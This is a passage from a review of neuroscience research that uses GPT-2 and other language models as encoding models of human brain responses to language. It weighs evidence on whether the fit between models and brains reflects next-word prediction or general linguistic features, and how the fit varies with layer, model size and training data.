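Next they applied the encoding model to about 1.8 million sentences from nine text collections and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high group included odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while the low group included plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new participants read both groups, mixed in with the original 1,000 sentences. Their responses were 85.7% higher for the high group than for the original sentences, and 97.5% lower for the low group. Four more participants read the sentences in blocks that each contained only one kind, and the differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%.

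The encoding model also did fairly well on individual sentences. Across all 1,500, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the responses measured in the three new people. Simulations suggested that even a perfect model would reach only 0.62, because people differ and the recordings are noisy. The sentences chosen for their extreme predictions help raise both figures. On the original 1,000 alone, the correlation was 0.30 out of a possible 0.39.

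This is a harder test than the usual one, since the predictions held for new people and for sentences quite unlike most of those used for fitting. However, it tests only the overall strength of the response, which simpler measures also track. Sentences to which GPT-2 XL assigned low probability, or that human raters found ungrammatical or implausible, tended to produce stronger responses, with correlations of 0.3 or a little more in size. Ratings of how common a sentence seemed had a correlation of −0.41 with the average response of ten people. That figure isn't directly comparable with the encoding model's, because averaging over more people removes more noise, but it suggests that much of the encoding model's success may not require 1,600 features. It may not require GPT-2 either, as an encoding model built on BERT-large also predicted the held-out responses well.

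The researchers also searched for sentences by altering a random sentence step by step to push the predicted response up or down. In two people, the texts meant to raise the response raised it by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not. Many of the texts looked like lists of words, and the regression had never been fitted to such lists. So the encoding model was useful for choosing among real sentences but less reliable for text unlike ordinary sentences.

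GPT-2 has also been useful for studying spontaneous conversation. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients with ECoG while they talked freely to each other. They used GPT-2, which they called "widely-used", to get a vector for every word, and fitted separate encoding models for speaking and listening. The speaker's activity was most predictable about 300 milliseconds before a word began, and the listener's about 250 milliseconds after it began.

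They then compared the predictions of the regression fitted to one person's brain with the other person's activity. The match was best between the speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before a word and the listener's about 125 milliseconds after its onset. Two brains can show similar activity in a conversation for many reasons, including gestures and background noise. The researchers could tie the similarity to particular words because they used only the part of the activity that GPT-2's vectors predicted.

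In this study's controls, static vectors taken from GPT-2, with the same number of features, gave a weaker link between speaker and listener. An untrained GPT-2, which still received the position of each word, accounted for only a small share of the link, and random vectors accounted for almost none. Untrained models therefore did not score high on this measure, although they had in the 2021 comparison. The main results held for BERT, so they don't depend on GPT-2's one-directional attention.

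Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022), in *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity*, tested whether GPT-2 fits a person's brain activity better when that person has understood the story. They used fMRI recordings of 101 people who had listened to some of seven stories and answered questions after each one. For each person and story, they predicted the recording from the eighth of GPT-2's twelve layers. Encoding performance, averaged over the brain, correlated at 0.50 with the comprehension score. The correlation was above 0.40 within each story, so it was not merely due to some stories being easier than others.

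Attention could also explain the correlation with comprehension. Someone who stops listening will answer the questions badly, and the recording will also contain less activity related to the story, so any good language model should predict it less well. Caucheteux and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with simple features of the speech, such as the rate of words and phonemes. Encoding performance with those features correlated with comprehension at only 0.17. This makes a purely acoustic explanation unlikely, but inattention could easily weaken the brain's response to meaning more than its response to sound. The result links GPT-2's features to activity that accompanies understanding, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 and the listener reach that understanding in the same way.

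In a further experiment, which required access to the model's internals, they limited how many preceding words a layer's attention could use. Longer spans generally improved both encoding performance and its correlation with comprehension, but in the first layer, a limit of ten words raised the correlation with comprehension by 0.06. They suggested that a transformer might become more brain-like if its attention span grew from layer to layer.

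Goldstein and colleagues (2025) used the order of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers to study the timing of brain responses. Using the ECoG recordings from the 30-minute podcast, they compressed each layer's vectors to 50 numbers and fitted a separate regression for every electrode, layer and time lag, with lags spaced 25 milliseconds apart. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area, early layers predicted activity best near the start of a word and deeper layers somewhat later. Layer number and the time of best prediction correlated at 0.85.

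The correlation was even higher in the anterior superior temporal gyrus (0.92) and the temporal pole (0.93), although only six electrodes covered the temporal pole. The middle superior temporal gyrus, which lies close to the early auditory cortex, showed no clear order. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the sequence of layers corresponds to a sequence of processing in the higher language areas. They found the same pattern with Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers.

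The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each layer builds on the one before, so the 48 layers are far from 48 independent observations. Deeper layers of GPT-2 also hold more information about the next word, which the listener hears a moment later, and this could explain some of the delay. Repeating the analysis with Llama 2 doesn't rule this out, since Llama 2 also learned to predict the next word.

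### Datasets and software

The "Podcast" ECoG dataset, which Zada and colleagues released in 2025, helped spread the use of GPT-2 XL. It contains recordings from 1,330 electrodes and five ready-made sets of features, ranging from the sound spectrum to GPT-2 XL vectors, in files whose rows match the words of the transcript. A student can therefore build a GPT-2 XL encoding model without running GPT-2. Tutorials cover each step, from downloading the recordings to fitting the regressions. In the accompanying analysis, GPT-2 XL gave the best predictions overall, though acoustic features did better in the early auditory cortex.

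All this makes GPT-2 XL the natural baseline for anyone testing a new model on the data, but researchers can also use the data without GPT-2. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, used the same recordings with WavLM, a model that works directly on sound. Fine-tuning WavLM to predict fMRI responses in other people improved its predictions for the podcast electrodes. Many of the dataset's creators have also moved on to larger models, in Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*.

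Software has had a similar influence. LITcoder is an open library that handles every step from aligning a transcript with the scans to scoring the predictions. It supports many models, but Binhuraib and colleagues used GPT-2 small to demonstrate most of the methodological choices. They found, for example, that averaging all the tokens for each scan gave better predictions than keeping only the last one, on all three of their story datasets. Adding delayed copies of the features also helped until the copies covered about 9 to 12 seconds in two datasets, and somewhat less in the third. These findings probably apply to other models too, but a laboratory that follows them is relying on tests with GPT-2 small.

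To study model size, Binhuraib and colleagues switched to Pythia, a family of open models designed for comparisons across sizes and stages of training. Pythia has more sizes than GPT-2 and extends well beyond GPT-2 XL, so its range of sizes is no longer one of GPT-2's advantages.

### Newer models beside GPT-2

In studies from 2025 and 2026, GPT-2 often appears as one of several models. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, chose GPT-2 small, BERT and a small Llama model partly because earlier brain research had "extensively studied" them. Hadidi and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as their main example, although their re-analysis found no consistent advantage for GPT-2's type of model. They repeated their key findings with three other models, including RWKV, a recent recurrent network.

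| Study | Version of GPT-2 | Models used with it |
|---|---|---|
| Binhuraib and colleagues | Small | Pythia |
| Ryskina and colleagues | All four | Qwen2.5, Vicuna, models for text and images |
| Goldstein and colleagues | XL | Llama 2 |
| Merlin and Toneva | Small | BERT, Llama 3.2 |
| Hadidi and colleagues | XL | RoBERTa, Llama 3.2, RWKV |

GPT-2 is unsuitable for some research questions. Ryskina and colleagues studied how the brain responds to the same concept in sentences, word clouds and pictures, and needed other models for the pictures because GPT-2 takes only text. In *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, eight Japanese speakers held conversations in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used a GPT model further trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 would have been a poor choice because OpenAI trained it mainly on English.

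GPT-2 can also take in only 1,024 tokens at once. *VIBE* (2025), a system that predicts fMRI responses to films, uses Qwen2.5 14B, which can take in 128,000. Its developers gave the model the full transcript of a clip at once, which produced better predictions than a sliding window of text. They suggested that the longer context captures scene changes and the structure of the story.

### The cost of a default

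If most studies use one model, researchers can mistake a peculiarity of that model for a fact about language models in general, or about the brain. Merlin and Toneva's experiment shows how this could happen. They trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text, then tested them on more than 200 language tasks. The BERT and Llama versions did significantly worse than control models. With GPT-2, the difference just missed significance on one fMRI dataset ($p = 0.055$). On the other dataset, the training had a weaker effect on GPT-2's fit to the brain, and the task results were inconsistent. If Merlin and Toneva had used only GPT-2, they would have had much less evidence for their conclusion that a loss of fit to the brain harms language ability.

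The layer that best predicts brain responses also varies between model families. In Antonello and colleagues' data, the OPT models, which resemble GPT-2, did best about three quarters of the way through the network, while the LLaMA models did best in relatively early layers and declined slowly after that. A claim about what middle layers have in common with the brain may therefore hold for one family but not another.

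The choice of model can even affect how researchers sort their data. Goldstein and colleagues analysed predictable and unpredictable words separately, counting a word as predictable if GPT-2 XL had ranked it as the most likely next word. There were 1,709 such words in the podcast. With a better language model, more words would have counted as predictable, and people might have found a different set of words predictable.

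Checking a result with a second model now takes little work. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) used encoding models built from several language models so that its predictions would not be "idiosyncratic to our choice of LLM". BERT differs from GPT-2 in its training task and in the direction of its attention, so agreement between the two rules out more model-specific explanations than agreement between GPT-2 and Llama, which share both.

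## 2022 to 2026: is the fit due to next-word prediction or to general features?

Schrimpf and colleagues argued that GPT-2 fits neural responses well because the model and the brain both predict upcoming words. The rival explanation is that predicting words is one of many ways to learn useful features of language, such as topic, word meaning and grammatical role, and that these features fit neural responses whether or not the brain predicts anything.

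Both explanations fit the 2021 correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores, so researchers have looked for cases where the two explanations imply different results. If the prediction account is right, brain activity should contain information about a word before the person hears it, and the hidden states that best predict the next word should explain some activity that other hidden states don't. If the feature account is right, encoding performance should depend on how widely useful a model's features are, even where the most widely useful features are not the best for predicting the next word.

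### Brain signals before a word begins

The most influential evidence for the prediction account comes from Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They first had volunteers read the transcript of the story in the "Podcast" ECoG dataset through a moving ten-word window and guess each next word, collecting 50 guesses per word. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2's probabilities correlated with the human success rates at 0.79, and the most common human guess matched GPT-2's most probable word about half the time.

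Those volunteers had been told to guess, so to find out whether people also predict spontaneously, the researchers used the ECoG recordings of patients who just listened to the podcast. Regressions on static GloVe vectors predicted activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. On average across these electrodes, a word's vector predicted activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

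A word's static vector can predict neural activity from before the word is heard simply because neighbouring words are related. To control for this, Goldstein and colleagues replaced GloVe with random vectors, one for each distinct word, and left out word pairs that occurred more than once in the podcast. They also tested whether the upcoming word's vector improved predictions when the regression already included the previous word's vector. The early signal remained under all of these controls.

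They then looked at words that were not among GPT-2's five most probable predictions. Brain activity matched the vector of GPT-2's top prediction before such a word began, and the vector of the word the speaker said after it began. Brain activity should follow this pattern when a listener expects one word and hears another.

Activity was also higher about 400 milliseconds after the start of an unexpected word, and it was higher before a word began when GPT-2's prediction was more certain. Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, found a related effect with fMRI in 27 Italians who listened to a 12-minute story. Surprisal from an Italian version of GPT-2 explained activity in temporal and frontal areas beyond what the duration, frequency and sound of the words explained. This effect is weaker evidence for prediction than the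 early signal, because an unexpected word may also be harder to fit into the sentence once heard, and the extra activity could reflect that effort.

Third, GPT-2's hidden states predicted activity at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 where GloVe did not, mostly in higher language areas. When Goldstein and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all occurrences of a word, the advantage over GloVe disappeared. Joining the GloVe vectors of the ten preceding words captured some of the context, but still predicted activity before word onset less well than GPT-2. These controls show that GPT-2's use of context matters. They don't favour the prediction account in particular, since context is just as important for working out what a word means.

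### Predictions several words ahead

GPT-2 learned to predict only the next token, but the brain might predict further ahead. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King tested this in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. They first predicted brain responses from the eighth of GPT-2's twelve layers, which gave a correlation of 0.23 in the best area, about 60% of the noise ceiling. They then added a "forecast window" to these features, made of GPT-2's vectors for seven consecutive words from later in the story. They reasoned that if the window improved the predictions, the brain must hold information about upcoming words that GPT-2's current hidden state lacks.

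Adding a window of upcoming words to the encoding model improved its performance by 23% on average. The gain was largest when the window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds of speech. The best window was slightly more distant for frontal and parietal areas than for temporal areas. Caucheteux and colleagues interpreted this as a hierarchy in which higher areas predict further into the future.

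The forecast window also contains information about the present. GPT-2's hidden state for a later word depends on everything before it, including the word the person is hearing now, so the window gives the regression a second description of the present that draws on later words. Caucheteux and colleagues partly dealt with this by replacing the real continuations with ones GPT-2 generated. The gain was smaller but similar in pattern. This rules out leakage from the real future text, but GPT-2 generates its continuations from the story so far, so the gain could still come from a richer description of what the person has already heard.

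Their last experiment avoids the problem by leaving future words out of the regression. They trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia with the additional task of predicting the eighth-layer hidden state of the word eight places ahead. Compared with a version trained only on next-word prediction, this raised encoding performance by a little over 2% in several frontal and parietal areas. The gain is small, and either explanation could account for it. A model trained to predict distant words probably learns more about the topic of a passage, which could improve the fit by itself.

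### Whether the early signal comes from the listener

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that the early signal can arise without any prediction. In a detective story, "Sherlock" often comes just before "Holmes", so the vector for "Holmes" partly reveals that the previous word was "Sherlock". Even if the brain responds only to the current word, a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", and it will look as if the brain had anticipated "Holmes".

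The researchers first reproduced the effect with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. A word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and predicted it better when the word was GPT-2 XL's most probable choice. The improvement was 17%, 25% and 46% in the three listeners, over somewhat different stretches of time.

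They then repeated the analysis without brain data, replacing the recordings with either the static vectors of the words spoken at each moment or a simple description of the sound. Neither can predict upcoming words, but both showed the early signal, and it was stronger for predictable words. The podcast from the 2022 study gave the same result.

Leaving out repeated word pairs, an earlier control, made no difference to the early signal in the sound. In a stricter control, the researchers subtracted from each vector everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's vector. After this, later vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted the earlier sound. A cleaned vector still identifies its word, so a regression that predicts sound from these vectors can learn what kind of sound tends to come before that word. A regression that predicts brain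 activity could do the same.

In a second MEG dataset, 27 listeners heard computer-generated speech. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain recordings and the sound. This is good evidence that the stimulus drives the effect, although the dataset also had less than a tenth as much data per person, which could have hidden a small advantage in the brain.

The same reasoning may explain the result for GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the vector of the guess is related to those words and could predict the brain's response to them.

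The early signal appears, as the prediction account implies, but it would probably appear whether or not the brain predicts upcoming words. Schönmann and colleagues don't dispute that people predict while they listen, and they note that reading times and brain responses vary with even small differences in predictability. As a better test, they propose checking whether the early signal in the brain is stronger than the text alone would produce. It was not in their MEG recordings, though ECoG is less noisy and might give a different result. In a commentary on this work, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding studies are correlational and that claims about how the brain works also need experiments that intervene.

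### Features that are useful for many tasks

Antonello and Alexander Huth had already set out the rival account in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They point out that engineers can adapt a model trained on next-word prediction to tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Predicting brain activity could be another such task.

They compared 97 sets of features taken from word embeddings, GPT-2 small and medium, BERT, translation models and programs that label words with their grammatical roles. For each set, they measured encoding performance in five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts, and how well a linear regression on the features could predict the next word. The two measures correlated at 0.847. The correlation reported in 2021 later failed to hold when the data were split into contiguous blocks, but this study used separate stories for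 training and testing.

Antonello and Huth then measured how general each set of features was. For each set, they trained a small linear network to reconstruct it from GloVe vectors through a bottleneck of 20 numbers, so the network had to keep the information that mattered most for that set. They used those 20 numbers to reconstruct each of the other sets, and scored the original set by how often its reconstructions were more accurate than those made from other sets' bottlenecks. Every bottleneck was the same size, so a wide hidden state could not score higher merely by having more features.

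Generality had a correlation of 0.864 with encoding performance. This is slightly higher than the correlation for next-word prediction, but the difference is not significant, so the comparison can't establish which of the two matters. Another correlation shows how little such results prove. Encoding performance also correlated, at 0.780, with how well a set of features could reconstruct the hidden states of an English-to-German translation model. By the logic of the prediction account, this would mean that the brain's aim in listening to English is to translate it into German, but none of the participants spoke fluent German.

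All three figures need some caution because many of the 97 sets are layers of the same few networks and so are not independent. This affects next-word prediction as much as generality. GPT-2's layers were at the top on all three measures. We would expect this on the first measure under the prediction account and on all three under the feature account.

### Changing next-word prediction within GPT-2

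If next-word prediction ability and the generality of features vary together across models, a researcher can try to separate their effects within one model. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, did this with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a compressed version of GPT-2, using the same *Harry Potter* recordings as Toneva and Wehbe.

First, they scrambled the order of the 20 words that the model received for each scan. The words stay the same, so a drop in encoding performance must come from losing something that depends on word order. Second, they trained GPT-2 further on other parts of the chapter, which improved both its next-word predictions and its fit to the brain responses on the held-out part.

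Neither change is enough alone, because each affects next-word prediction together with other things. The researchers therefore combined them. Let $\Delta$ be the encoding performance of a model with intact text minus its performance with scrambled text. Information about single words cancels out in this subtraction, which leaves

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{next word}} + \Delta_{\text{other}} .$$

They stopped the further training at a point where scrambling harmed next-word prediction about equally in the tuned and the original model. If the contribution of next-word prediction to the fit is linear, it cancels out as well:

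$$\Delta^{\text{tuned}} - \Delta^{\text{original}} \approx \Delta^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{other}} - \Delta^{\text{original}}_{\text{other}} .$$

Whatever remains must come from something else, perhaps the meaning of phrases or the structure of events.

With all three models, some of the fit remained in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. But Merlin and Toneva could not establish statistical significance with eight people who varied a good deal. The method also assumes a linear relation between next-word prediction and fit, and in their data the correlation between the two was only 0.61. The remainder was smaller in GPT-2 medium than in the smaller models. Merlin and Toneva did not try GPT-2 large or XL because they thought the chapter was too short for larger models to learn much from it.

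In the same study, the tuned model with scrambled text predicted the next word better than the original model with intact text, but it fitted the brain worse. Better next-word prediction is therefore not enough for a better fit, although scrambled text is so unlike GPT-2's training data that it may also disturb the hidden states in other ways. Because every version of the model had learned by predicting words, the experiment cannot show whether a good fit requires that training.

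### Why the middle layers fit best

Comparing the layers of a single network is another way to test the two explanations. All the layers are trained together on the same text, but the last ones are the best at predicting the next word. If the fit is due to the brain's own predictions, the last layers should fit neural responses best, or at least explain some activity that no other layer can.

Antonello and Huth tested this in GPT-2 small and medium. Next-word prediction improved almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Encoding performance peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through and then fell steeply. An average over the cortex could still hide a small area that does represent the next word, so for GPT-2 small they compared the best layer, the ninth, with the twelfth and last. They fitted one regression on the ninth layer and another on both layers together. The difference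 is the variance that only the last layer explains:

$$U_{12} = R^2_{9+12} - R^2_{9} .$$

On average this was slightly below zero, because the additional features contributed more noise than information. The ninth layer explained some variance that the last layer did not, but the last layer explained no significant variance beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex.

This is the clearest case in which an expectation of the prediction account failed. A defender can say that the brain predicts meanings or events instead of particular words, or that fMRI is too slow to pick up word-by-word predictions. Antonello and Huth accept that both are possible. They see their results as a reason to stop citing encoding studies as evidence for prediction in the brain, not as evidence against it. But they ask anyone who believes in more abstract predictions to say what measurement could disprove the idea.

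Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, proposed a reason why the middle layers fit brain responses best. On their account, the earlier layers combine words into increasingly abstract features of the text. The later layers turn these features into probabilities for the next token and lose information irrelevant to that prediction. The fit peaks where the first phase gives way to the second.

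To measure how rich the features are at each layer, they used intrinsic dimension. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify a point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is two. Hidden states may likewise have thousands of numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways. An estimate comes from the distances between neighbouring points. If points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. With $r_k$ as the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, going from $k$ to $2k$ neighbours gives

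$$2 = \left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^{d}, \qquad d = \frac{\log 2}{\log\left(r_{2k}/r_k\right)} .$$

Cheng and Antonello applied a statistical estimator that relies on this ratio to the hidden states for 10,000 snippets of ordinary text.

"Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models" (2024) examined three OPT models and one Pythia model, using fMRI from three people who had listened to 20 hours of stories. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain responses better, and the correlation between intrinsic dimension and encoding performance ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, encoding performance peaked at layer 17, and the error in predicting the next token fell sharply from that layer on. In Pythia the change was more gradual.

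High correlations of this kind are easy to get, since neighbouring layers are alike and any two curves that rise and then fall tend to correlate. Pythia's training provides more convincing evidence. The peak in intrinsic dimension started at a different layer and moved during training until it settled at layer 13, which also fitted brain responses best. A layer's position in the network therefore can't fully explain the match.

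Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the test to six language models, three speech models and the podcast ECoG recordings, and compared intrinsic dimension directly with surprisal. To measure surprisal, they trained a separate output stage on each layer, so that the results for early layers would better reflect the information those layers contained about the next token. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with encoding performance across the layers of the six language models. A correlation near −1 for surprisal, where lower is better, or near 1 for intrinsic dimension would mean that the measure predicts encoding performance well.

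| Measure of each layer | fMRI | ECoG |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Intrinsic dimension and surprisal are related, so the researchers also included both in one statistical model, together with the layers of the speech models. For fMRI, an increase of one standard deviation in intrinsic dimension was associated with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations in encoding performance, and surprisal had no effect. For ECoG, the effect of intrinsic dimension was 0.97, about four times that of surprisal, but surprisal still had a significant effect. The objection that fMRI is too slow to detect word-level prediction may therefore be partly right.

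Cheng and colleagues then trained the speech model WavLM directly on fMRI responses, which raised its encoding performance, its intrinsic dimension and the amount of word-meaning information in its hidden states. A high intrinsic dimension isn't enough to produce a good fit, however. Random features with a high intrinsic dimension reached a correlation of at most about 0.04, while the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. Cheng and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension reflects rich features but doesn't itself cause the fit. Only the training experiment intervened on a model's fit to the brain, and it used one speech model, so the evidence for language models like GPT-2 is still correlational.

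Intrinsic dimension also doesn't reveal what the features are. *Back to the Feature* (2026) tries to identify them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper reports that different features predict ECoG activity in temporal and frontal areas, and that the features that predict activity before a word begins differ from those that predict it afterwards. The second result is consistent with the prediction account, but relations between neighbouring words could also produce it.

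### The same story in three languages

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found little support for either explanation of the middle layers. The study used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The main model was mBERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages. The researchers held out one whole section of the story at a time for testing.

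Surprisal fell from layer to layer, with a sharp drop at the end, and intrinsic dimension peaked at the tenth of twelve layers. Neither curve resembled the curve for encoding performance. The layers hardly differed in their fit, and for most pairs of layers, most of the 416 brain regions showed no significant difference. A check with GPT-2 on the English recordings gave similar results.

This is a weaker test of the two accounts than it first seems. If all layers fit about equally well, surprisal and intrinsic dimension have little variation to explain. The models received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave theirs at least 256 tokens of context. A short context gives later layers less information to use. The surprisal values came from mBERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so they don't measure next-word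 prediction as GPT-2's do.

The comparison with static embeddings is harder for the abstraction account to explain. FastText, a static embedding similar to GloVe, fitted the brain as well as mBERT's last layer or slightly better in all three languages. Context did add something in English, where mBERT's last layer explained variance in 46 regions that the model's own input vectors did not, while the input vectors explained no variance beyond the last layer. But these regions were not concentrated in the areas usually associated with context. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the fit comes from information about word meaning that every layer retains. That would be a simpler feature account, in which the useful features are fairly general but not very abstract. *The Little Prince* has simple sentences and a straightforward plot, so context may matter more in other texts.

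### Models trained on computer code

All these studies used models trained on human language. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, changed the training text but kept the task, next-token prediction, the same. He trained 25 models with the GPT-2 small architecture, five on each of five collections. One was TinyStories, which contains simple English stories. The other four were Python programs, C programs, and the same C programs translated into assembly and into machine code. Three untrained models with the same architecture served as a reference.

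The scores are raw correlations averaged over all twelve layers. Pereira-243 is the smaller of the two experiments in Pereira2018, and Tuckute2024 is the average response to 1,000 sentences from the study that used GPT-2 XL to choose sentences.

| Dataset | Untrained | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
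| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the first two datasets, models trained on English predicted neural responses clearly better than models trained on code, and training on code barely changed the fit. On the other two, English and code did not differ significantly. Models trained on English outperformed untrained models by about as much as they outperformed those trained on code, but with only three untrained models, that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

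Training a network to predict the next token is therefore not enough to make it fit the brain. This rules out the simplest form of the prediction account, in which the shared task produces the similarity regardless of the training material. A more careful version remains possible, because a model trained on machine code can't predict English words either. But in that version the fit depends on what a model has learned about English, as it does in the feature account. The results also limit the feature account, because code has nested parts and references to things defined earlier, yet learning that structure did not improve the fit. Parra had considered that models trained on more abstract programming languages might fit the brain better, with Python first and machine code last, but this order never appeared. The comparison among programming languages is loose, since the models went through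 the Python collection nearly seven times but saw only about a third of the assembly.

In two further experiments, Parra altered the English stories before training. In one, he replaced each content word with its own made-up word throughout, which kept the patterns of use intact. The average correlation on Pereira-243 was 0.115, compared with 0.107 for the normal stories. In the other, he shuffled the word order, which removes most of what a model could learn about which word comes next. Encoding performance fell by only 0.004, too little to distinguish from chance with three models per condition. If a larger experiment confirms this, much of what English training adds on this dataset must come from which words occur together, and little from their order.

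## From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL: what changes within the family

Parra kept the architecture of GPT-2 small and changed the training text. The four published versions of GPT-2 differ in size but share the same training text, training task, tokenizer and context limit, so none of these can explain differences in their encoding performance.

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between the 43 models of 2021, but it still doesn't isolate a single cause. Depth and width grow together, and they determine the number of parameters. For a transformer of GPT-2's design with $L$ layers and width $d$, the total is approximately

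$$N \approx 12Ld^2 + 51{,}281\,d .$$

If $d$ is the length of the vector that represents each token, each layer has about $4d^2$ weights for attention and $8d^2$ for a small network that processes each token separately. The model also stores one vector of length $d$ for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and each of the 1,024 positions. In total, GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 XL has 1.56 billion, which is why some papers list XL at 1.5 billion and others at 1.6 billion.

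GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a width of 768, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. OpenAI released no version that changes only depth or only width, so comparisons within the family can't separate their effects. The larger versions also predict text better. A wider model gives the regression more features, and a deeper one gives the experimenter more layers to choose from. Either could raise GPT-2 XL's score without making it more similar to the brain.

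DistilGPT-2 is a partial exception. Hugging Face trained this compressed model to imitate GPT-2 small, and it has the same width of 768 but only six layers and 82 million parameters. If GPT-2 small fits better than distilGPT-2, the number of features can't be the reason, but the two models still differ in both depth and training.

### Scores by size

Four studies tested all four sizes of GPT-2 on brain recordings, but their articles state few scores for individual sizes. Schrimpf and colleagues give figures for GPT-2 XL and show the other sizes in a bar chart, and Hong and colleagues plot each size as a point. The data files for the original comparison and for the re-analysis by Hadidi and colleagues contain exact scores for the three 2021 datasets. The table gives the results stated in the articles.

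| Study | Data | Held-out data | Best layers | Error bars | Result by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues | Pereira2018 | Shuffled | Middle to late | Median absolute deviation, 10 people | XL close to 100% |
| Schrimpf and colleagues | Fedorenko2016 | Shuffled | Early | Median absolute deviation, 5 people | XL close to 100% |
| Schrimpf and colleagues | Blank2014 | Shuffled | Middle to late | Median absolute deviation, 5 people | XL 32% |
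| Hadidi and colleagues | Pereira2018 | Contiguous | Middle | Standard error, 10 people | No test between sizes |
| Hadidi and colleagues | Fedorenko2016 | Contiguous | Early middle | Standard error, 5 people | No test between sizes |
| Hadidi and colleagues | Blank2014 | Contiguous | Early | Standard error, 5 people | No test between sizes |
| Hong and colleagues | Podcast (ECoG) | Contiguous | Relatively earlier in larger models | Standard error, 160 electrodes | Higher for larger models |
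| Ryskina and colleagues | 180 concepts (fMRI) | Five folds of single stimuli | Middle | Standard error, 17 people | No strong differences |

The 2021 article does not report a test comparing GPT-2 XL, which performed best overall, with GPT-2 large. The trends it reports for model size and number of layers are across all 43 models.

Schrimpf and colleagues corrected an error in the context that the models received for Pereira2018 and found that the new scores correlated very closely with the old ones, so the error probably doesn't affect how the model sizes rank in that comparison. The shuffled splits are a more serious problem because they inflate some models' scores more than others' and can change which layers seem best.

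The re-analysis compared types of model, not sizes. Its most relevant result on size comes from the six unidirectional transformers carried over from 2021, which are mostly versions of GPT-2. Hadidi and colleagues tested whether those with lower perplexity had higher encoding performance. Only one test was significant ($p = 0.022$), on Pereira2018 with the last token's hidden state. With three datasets and three ways of combining tokens, one such result could easily be chance. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.73 to be significant in a one-sided test, so the re-analysis could easily have missed a moderate trend. Hadidi and colleagues also warn that small, noisy datasets may put larger models at a disadvantage, because the regression has more features with which to fit noise.

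The small number of participants makes the order even harder to establish. Some people's recordings are easier to predict than others', but every version of GPT-2 is scored on the same people, so it is best to compare the versions within each person. Hadidi and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this. With five people, as in Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, the lowest possible one-sided $p$-value is $1/2^5$, or about 0.031, and only when the larger model does better in all five. The four sizes form six pairs, and a standard correction for six tests requires a $p$-value below about 0.008, so this test can't establish the full order on those two datasets. Pereira2018 has ten people, which is enough for the test to detect a consistent difference.

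The best evidence for an effect of size within the family comes from Hong and colleagues, who included distilGPT-2 and tested every model on held-out stretches of the podcast. Larger models predicted brain activity better in all four model families they tested, including GPT-2. The trend held when they reduced every model's hidden states to 50 numbers, so width alone doesn't explain it.

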